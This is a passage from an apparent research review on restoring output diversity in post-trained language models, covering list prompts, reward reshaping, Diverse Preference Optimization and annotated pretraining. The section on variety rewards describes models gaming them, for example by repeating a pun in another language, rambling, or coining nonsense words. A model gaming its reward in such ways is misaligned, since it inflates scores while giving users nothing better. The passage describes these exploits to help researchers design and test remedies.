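| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
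|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for 93% of the improvement. The remaining 0.08 points could easily be chance, since people rated only 90 pairs per task across all three methods. For poems and stories, most of the improvement came when the probabilities were added.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no consistent advantage. In their plain prompt, they ask the model to list all the answers it can think of. They add up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divide by the total for 200 distinct, perfect answers, so 50 answers can reach at most 25%. The table gives the results for 50 answers to prompts from NoveltyBench.

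| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with probabilities | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Instructions adapted from verbalized sampling, without probabilities | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| Verbalized sampling's own instructions | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The plain list did best with both models, and adding probabilities to it lowered GPT-4o's score by about a fifth. But the quality scores came from a reward model, which will undervalue unusual answers if it is biased toward familiar ones. The two studies also used lists of different lengths. Together they suggest that users should try a plain list first, and that asking for probabilities may help with longer creative writing.

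Asking a model for a list of answers can lower their quality. When Liu and colleagues picked one of 18 models at random for each prompt, 50 separate requests produced an average of 13.7 different answers, with a mean quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for lists doubled the number of different answers to 27.8 but lowered the mean quality to 3.7. Answers also got worse further down a list, and on another set of prompts they were only about a third as long.

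### Describing a range of answers without sampling from it

The list prompt may work because a model can describe a range of answers even when it can't choose among them at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o on simple targets, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The error was the total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Eight prompts that asked for one answer per call had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of examples or for probabilities reduced the error to 0.03.

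When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. Forbidding 42 didn't solve the problem, because the model then chose 37 in 52% of calls. Someone who needs a random choice should therefore ask the model for the options and have an ordinary program pick one at random.

Asking the model once for the distribution of public opinion also works better for opinion surveys, with an average error of 0.22 on 100 questions, compared with 0.46 when the model answered as 100 different people. Simulations that need a separate answer from each person can vary the wording and the order of the options, which reduced the error to 0.36 without extra model calls.

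A list of probabilities is enough for a survey, but a story also requires the full text. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) first prompts a model for several approaches to a problem, then develops each in a separate call. Each list of approaches takes one extra call, but developing them separately might avoid the short, weak answers that appear late in a long list.

Another option is to choose a different model for each prompt. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict which of their 18 models would give the best set of answers to each prompt. The answers from the models it chose scored 26.3% out of a possible 100% on their measure of diversity and quality, compared with 23.8% for the best single model. Choosing the right model every time would have scored 33.0%. The system took two to three times as long as the best single model.

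### Whether lost perspectives can still be called up

Prompting can restore diversity only if the model can still produce the missing outputs. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish a model that favours one view by default from one that can no longer express another view when asked. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. This default is harmless as long as the assistant adapts to the user.

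Researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side. At each stage, they tested which side each model chose by default and whether it could follow a description of the other side.

At first, the models could take either side when instructed. As training continued, they increasingly gave the favoured answer even when told to take the other side, including on topics absent from the training data. This happened with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. In free-form answers, the models lost this ability later, and some could still argue for a view they no longer chose in the multiple-choice test.

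The researchers then asked the model which of the two answers expressed the view described. When the model failed to follow an instruction, it usually failed this recognition test too, so it was usually not just refusing. The researchers then briefly trained the Llama models on recognition questions. Both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The two kinds of question had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

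Such a quick recovery suggests that the models still had the other view after training, but that it had become hard to elicit. These models learned from deliberately one-sided data, though, and a commercial assistant may lose much less because it learns from many kinds of examples. The experiment shows that a prompt can stop working if training goes far enough, and that Dierking and colleagues' extra training can help when that happens.

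### Undoing part of the training

Developers who have the weights of both the base model and the assistant can undo part of the change between them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this on OLMo-2 by adding different fractions of the change made by SFT to the base model. The average sampling error was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.410 with 125% of it. Keeping only part of the change would presumably also weaken the model's ability to follow instructions.

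*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores only selected layers of the network. When every method generated 128 answers per prompt, this one gave the most diverse answers in all three model families tested, and most of the answers remained correct. The advantage held when all the models used verbalized sampling, so the two remedies can work together. Restoring the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the network instead worked less well.

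### Changing the objective

Weakening the KL penalty isn't a reliable fix on its own. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening or removing it can help a model find more solutions over many attempts, but often makes training unstable. The model may then exploit errors in the reward or become less accurate on the first attempt.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the formula for the distribution that training aims for to work out how much extra reward a rare good answer needs. MARA sets a standard for a good answer and picks one good answer *z* that the reference model already gives often. Every other good answer *y* then receives the reward

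$$r_{\text{new}}(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose the "mugged" pun scores 1.0, the joke about cold brew scores 0.9, and both count as good. The reference model produces the pun 100 times as often. At β = 0.1, ordinary training would make the pun 272 times as likely as the cold brew joke. MARA raises the cold brew joke's reward to the pun's 1.0, then adds 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46, to make up for its rarity. With that reward of 1.46, training makes the two jokes equally likely.

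GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But the method depends heavily on the standard for a good answer. If a reward model mistakenly rates a garbled joke as good, MARA will train the model towards producing it as often as the pun, even if the reference model produces it a million times less often. This risk should be smaller when a program can check the answers.

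Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty that β normally controls together. If λ is the weight on entropy and β the weight on text that the reference model finds probable, a perfectly trained model follows

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose again that the reference model tells the pun 100 times as often as the cold brew joke, and that 60% of people prefer the pun. With both weights at 0.1, the trained model tells the pun about 5,800 times as often. Doubling only the entropy weight reduces this ratio to 76, and raising that weight to 1 reduces the ratio to 2.4.

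The effect resembles a higher temperature, but it applies to whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, so a model can pick a strange word that no sensible sentence can follow. In the paper's example, a model trained with DPO wrote two stories, both about a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code. The model trained with soft preference learning used two different names and its stories stayed readable, although one introduced an unexplained character.

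Quality still fell when the entropy weight was too high, and Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a moderate setting.

### Changing the training data

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO objective but changes which answers it compares. For each prompt, the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. The winner is the most unusual answer among those scoring close to the highest, and the loser is the most common type of answer among those scoring close to the lowest.

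Suppose a model writes 100 coffee jokes of four kinds:

| Joke | Score | How often | Ordinary DPO | Diverse Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mugged" pun | 9.0 | 60 | Winner | – |
| Cold brew takes a gap year | 8.5 | 5 | – | Winner |
| A flat remark that coffee is hot | 3.0 | 30 | – | Loser |
| Garbled text | 1.0 | 5 | Loser | – |

Ordinary DPO makes the model more likely to tell a joke it already tells too often, and discourages a failure that was already rare. The new pair trains the model to tell a good joke it rarely tells and to avoid a common bad one.

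In one test, the model invented people with a name, a birthplace and an occupation. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, named more than 10% of them Astrid. The new method made these details up to 45.6% more diverse than ordinary DPO did. Lanchantin and colleagues also report a 74.6% increase in "story diversity", but in that test the model wrote only five keywords for each story, and varied keywords could still lead to the same plot.

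A more compute-intensive approach starts in pretraining. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) put a short description before each pretraining document, listing features such as its topic, genre and the people in it. The model therefore learns to plan a text before writing it. During SFT, it learns to write good answers from these descriptions but isn't trained to predict the descriptions themselves. This is meant to keep its range of plans as wide as it was after pretraining.

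When someone asks for a story, the model first writes a description and then a story that fits it. On stories beginning "Once upon a time", a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between ordinary SFT and the base model. The paper reports a loss of diversity up to six times smaller than with SFT. Springer and colleagues found that prompting did not close the gap in the existing Qwen and Llama models they tested, even when they asked for several varied stories at once.

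The method can't repair an existing assistant unless its developers repeat at least some of the pretraining. It also addresses narrowing caused by SFT, so its success isn't evidence about whether training on predicted approval makes outputs less novel.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses a base model only to prepare the training data. The base model and an assistant write each answer together, with the base model supplying words where many continuations are plausible and the assistant supplying punctuation and more predictable words. Special markers show which passages came from the base model. Training on 12,000 of these answers teaches the assistant to insert the markers and switch styles by itself.

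People judged the new model's stories more creative than the original assistant's in 70.3% of comparisons. Automatic scores for relevance and coherence fell in all five models tested. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for example, relevance fell from 4.91 to 4.31 out of 5. But a reward model for writing quality gave the new stories higher scores in four of the five. Sahu and colleagues describe quality as generally competitive, but someone who wants a story that sticks closely to the request may prefer the original assistant.

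### When a reward for variety goes wrong

Another approach is to reward answers for being different from one another. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does this by giving one model six numbered roles, with instructions as simple as "You are role 3". All six roles answer the same prompt. Each answer earns a reward for quality and another for its distance from the most similar of the other five.

When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. On tests of open-ended writing and scientific ideas, its average embedding distance was 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the paper's strongest model trained with Diverse Preference Optimization. Its accuracy on general tests was also 7 percentage points higher than that model's. Without the role instruction, the trained model gives a single ordinary answer, so the variety need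 not affect requests that don't need it.

A reward like this is easy to exploit. Suppose all six roles tell the "mugged" pun, with a similarity of 0.9 between any two versions. The paper's formula gives each a diversity reward of (1 − 0.9)/2, or 0.05. If one role tells the same pun in Finnish and its similarity to the others falls to 0.3, its reward rises sevenfold to 0.35, but the user gets the same joke in a language they may not read. Rambling or changing the subject can raise the reward in a similar way.

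*Forty Shades of Blue* penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors. It gives the diversity reward only to answers whose quality score passes a threshold. The threshold is the lowest score among five answers from the original model, plus an adjustable amount. If that amount is small, answers worse than the original model's usual ones may pass. A reward model supplies the quality scores, so an answer that it overrates can still pass.

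Rewarding novelty instead of diversity creates similar problems. If the reward counts phrases that don't appear on the web, a model can raise its score by renaming the coffee "Zorblax" and telling the old pun in new words. If the reward measures how improbable the text is under a base model, nonsense may score best. Developers can add penalties, but only for tricks they have already thought of.

### A checklist for accepting a remedy

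Any claim that a remedy restores useful variety should pass five checks.

1. Hold quality fixed. Researchers can count only the answers that meet the same standard, or adjust both systems until their average quality is equal. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a small OLMo model gave 42.6 different answers out of 50, but their average quality was only 3.0 out of 10.

2. Use human judges as well as AI judges. People should rate both quality and variety, without knowing which system wrote the answers. They also need to read sets of answers, because a trick that works once may appear in every story. An AI judge can cover far more examples, but it shouldn't be the model that supplied the reward during training.

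3. Compare equal numbers of answers. Suppose a model chooses evenly among 20 jokes. Five requests for one joke will produce about 4.5 different jokes, while five requests for five jokes will produce about 14.5 if the model still draws each one independently. The count has tripled because the second test collected 25 jokes, not because the model has changed. Researchers should also report the cost of any extra calls, longer outputs or additional models.

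4. Include a plain list prompt. If asking the original assistant for ten different ideas works as well as the remedy, most users don't need the remedy. For a method that trains a model to play different roles, the original model should also get the same role instructions, since some of the variety may come from the instructions alone.

5. Test novelty separately. This means comparing the answers with existing work, for example by searching for both the wording and the underlying idea, and by asking readers who know the field.

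The fifth check matters even for a remedy that works as intended. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, and its average answer closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of training text. That is a good result for a method meant to recover what a model learned in pretraining, but the answers it recovers may include nothing new.
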